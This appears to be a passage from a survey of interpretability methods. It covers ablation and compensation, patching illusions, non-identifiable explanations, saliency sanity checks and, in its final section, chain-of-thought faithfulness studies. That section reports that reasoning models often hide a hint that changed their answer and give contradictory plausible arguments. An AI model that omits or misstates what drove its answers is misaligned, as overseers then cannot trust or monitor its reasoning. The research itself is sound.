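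Ahmad and colleagues argue that all compensation works this way. They tested four language models on true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then varied the dose in these neurons and measured how 81 later neurons and directions responded. Sixty-eight responded roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. If a component had switched on only when the main neurons failed, its response would have stayed flat and then risen.

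The same rule held for seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about who gave a book to whom, and all seven pushed against the main signal. This is good evidence for the components they tested, but two narrow tasks can't show that all compensation works this way, and they had selected the 81 neurons and directions for their connection with words for truth and falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results from removing ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M. Heads that normally suppress copied words weakened until they had almost no effect, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, and backup heads contributed more. But when the researchers blocked only the direct signal from the removed heads to the backups, the backups did not respond in the same way, so they must have been reacting at least partly to other changes in the network.

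Components often oppose each other even when none has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what consecutive layers add to a model's activations. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. The average similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Researchers first noticed backup heads in GPT-2, which was one of the exceptions, so this kind of reversal can't explain all compensation.

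### From "no effect" to "not used"

An analyst who removes a factor and sees no effect has only weak grounds for concluding that the model doesn't use it, given the evidence on compensation. The factor may have contributed a great deal until she removed it, or it may be one of several that are each sufficient for the decision.

The sentences about who gave a book to whom show how large the error can be. GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the other name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for the rest. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

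Gong and colleagues also prove that tests on the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a unit that does nothing. The two can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone. Leino and colleagues' influence measure uses only the gradient, so it would miss the backup too.

To fix this, they measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads they removed, not only on how much the removal damaged the model. However, the analyst must already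 know which heads are the main ones.

Compensation matters less for some purposes than for others. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone searching for a circuit only has to decide which parts belong in it. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even after the model has compensated for much of the loss. An auditor who wants to show that a hiring model ignores race needs stronger evidence, because she is relying on the absence of an effect. Karvonen and Marks reset the race direction in every layer at once, which at least made it harder for later layers to restore it.

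### Routes that the model does not normally use

An intervention can also have an effect when the factor normally has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when someone patches a direction, copying its value from another input. Their toy network has three hidden units and simply returns its input:

unit 1 = x, unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = x

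output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 has no connection to the output. Unit 2 does, but it is always 0. Suppose the input is 1 and the analyst patches in values from an input of 5:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction (1, 1, 0) patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

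The direction (1, 1, 0) combines units 1 and 2 equally. Their sum is 1 on the original input and 5 on the other input, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. This switches on unit 2, and the output changes exactly as if the analyst had patched unit 3. She could conclude that the network stores its input in units 1 and 2, although neither normally affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, again with the sentences about two names. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. In the neurons of one layer, patching this direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. When they first removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all the layer's neurons increased the lead by 8%. They also found a direction with a stronger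 effect after giving the layer random weights, so finding one is poor evidence that the layer has learned anything relevant.

Distributed alignment search worked much better on the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along the direction it found there reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. After the corresponding inactive part of the direction was removed, the reduction was 127.5%. Patching the whole residual stream at that point reduced the lead by 123.6%.

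### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks spread information over many units. Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also classifies unit 3 in the toy network as one, although everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the signal. If one removes the part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

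This calculation uses a shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with directions of length 1, and at that length both unit 3 and the supposedly illusory direction keep their full effect. The test can't distinguish the two with either length because the toy network has a single output. Only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and removing the inactive part of any other direction leaves that same one. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since describing the hidden layer in different coordinates would swap the two directions' roles.

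Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the layer of neurons made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. The correct name's lead over the wrong one can shrink by half without changing the answer, for instance if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that removing half the lead is a lot for one component, because three such components together would reverse the answer.

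The criticism of another experiment, on recalling facts, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test by forcing one particular answer, even if it has nothing to do with how the model recalls facts in general.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and, like Makelov and colleagues, found that the layer of neurons carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The two groups disagree about what to conclude when a direction in such a layer can still change the answer. Makelov and colleagues seem right to discount the direction as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, because copying the whole layer's activation from the other sentence did not move the answer towards the other name. That comparison takes one extra run and doesn't depend on the disputed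 test.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass every test. In the lender's network, P alone reproduces the approval of anyone with two good documents, and so does T alone. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a given standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), they searched small trained networks for explanations that met strict causal criteria, and found many different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, as well as several valid interpretations of a given circuit.

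These interpretations can conflict. For example, a network might return 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An analyst could say that it checks for "at least one" and rules out "both", or that it checks for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Both procedures give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found that different algorithms could fit the same network, and that each could fit in more than one place.

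An exhaustive search is possible in small networks, but it is uncertain how often several explanations fit the same evidence in large language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) nevertheless argues that this problem causes many of the field's failures. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence, along with the tests that would narrow them down.

In an influence-directed explanation, a unit's influence is a single number once the analyst has chosen the slice, the quantity of interest and the distribution of interest. That number doesn't establish what the unit represents or whether another slice would have given an equally good explanation.

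### Comparison with a random network

Pixel maps need a more basic test, because a map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two such tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. The other trains a network on the same images with shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the trained network learned.

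An ordinary gradient should change when the model's weights change. For the model w1x1 + w2x2, the gradients are w1 and w2, so new weights give a new explanation. Other methods can copy parts of the input image into the explanation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) multiplied each pixel by its gradient in a network trained on shuffled labels, and the outline of a handwritten 3 was still visible. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers in VGG16, a method that traces relevance back through the network still showed the shape of a bird. A modified version of the method removed much of that shape.

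Later work complicated the results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the maps before and after fell almost to 0 when the researchers randomised only the last layer. They suggest that random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case part of the change is noise.

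*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the images. The paper used artificial pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to identify only one. Both the plain gradient and *guided backpropagation*, a method that alters the gradients on their way back to the pixels, then passed. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. If the maps from a trained and a random network both show a bird, the reason may therefore be that the photograph contains little else.

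The checks are useful for rejecting a method, but passing them proves little, because a method that drew a new random picture for each set of weights would also pass. The comparison is still worth making for other kinds of explanation, as Heap and colleagues showed with labels for sparse features.

### The model's own account

Many current language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An analyst can also treat this text as the model's proposed explanation of its answer and compare it with a measured influence.

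In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Because the researchers added the hint themselves, they knew it had made a difference, as in Karvonen and Marks's check on Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions.

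An account that omits the hint is incomplete, but the steps the model did write may also have affected its answer. Researchers can test those steps by changing them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after half the steps are deleted, the deleted steps were not necessary. As with P and T, the model may still have used them.

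Contradictions are another sign that a model's stated reason may not drive its answer. A model might answer "yes" when someone asks whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when they swap the rivers, with a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies and found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

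*Lie to Me* cites a similar result for three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, although that test used only hints in which the user suggests an answer. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is whether a reader could tell from the reasoning what drove the answer. A model may write nothing false and still leave out the factor that mattered most. Monitorability varies sharply between model families.
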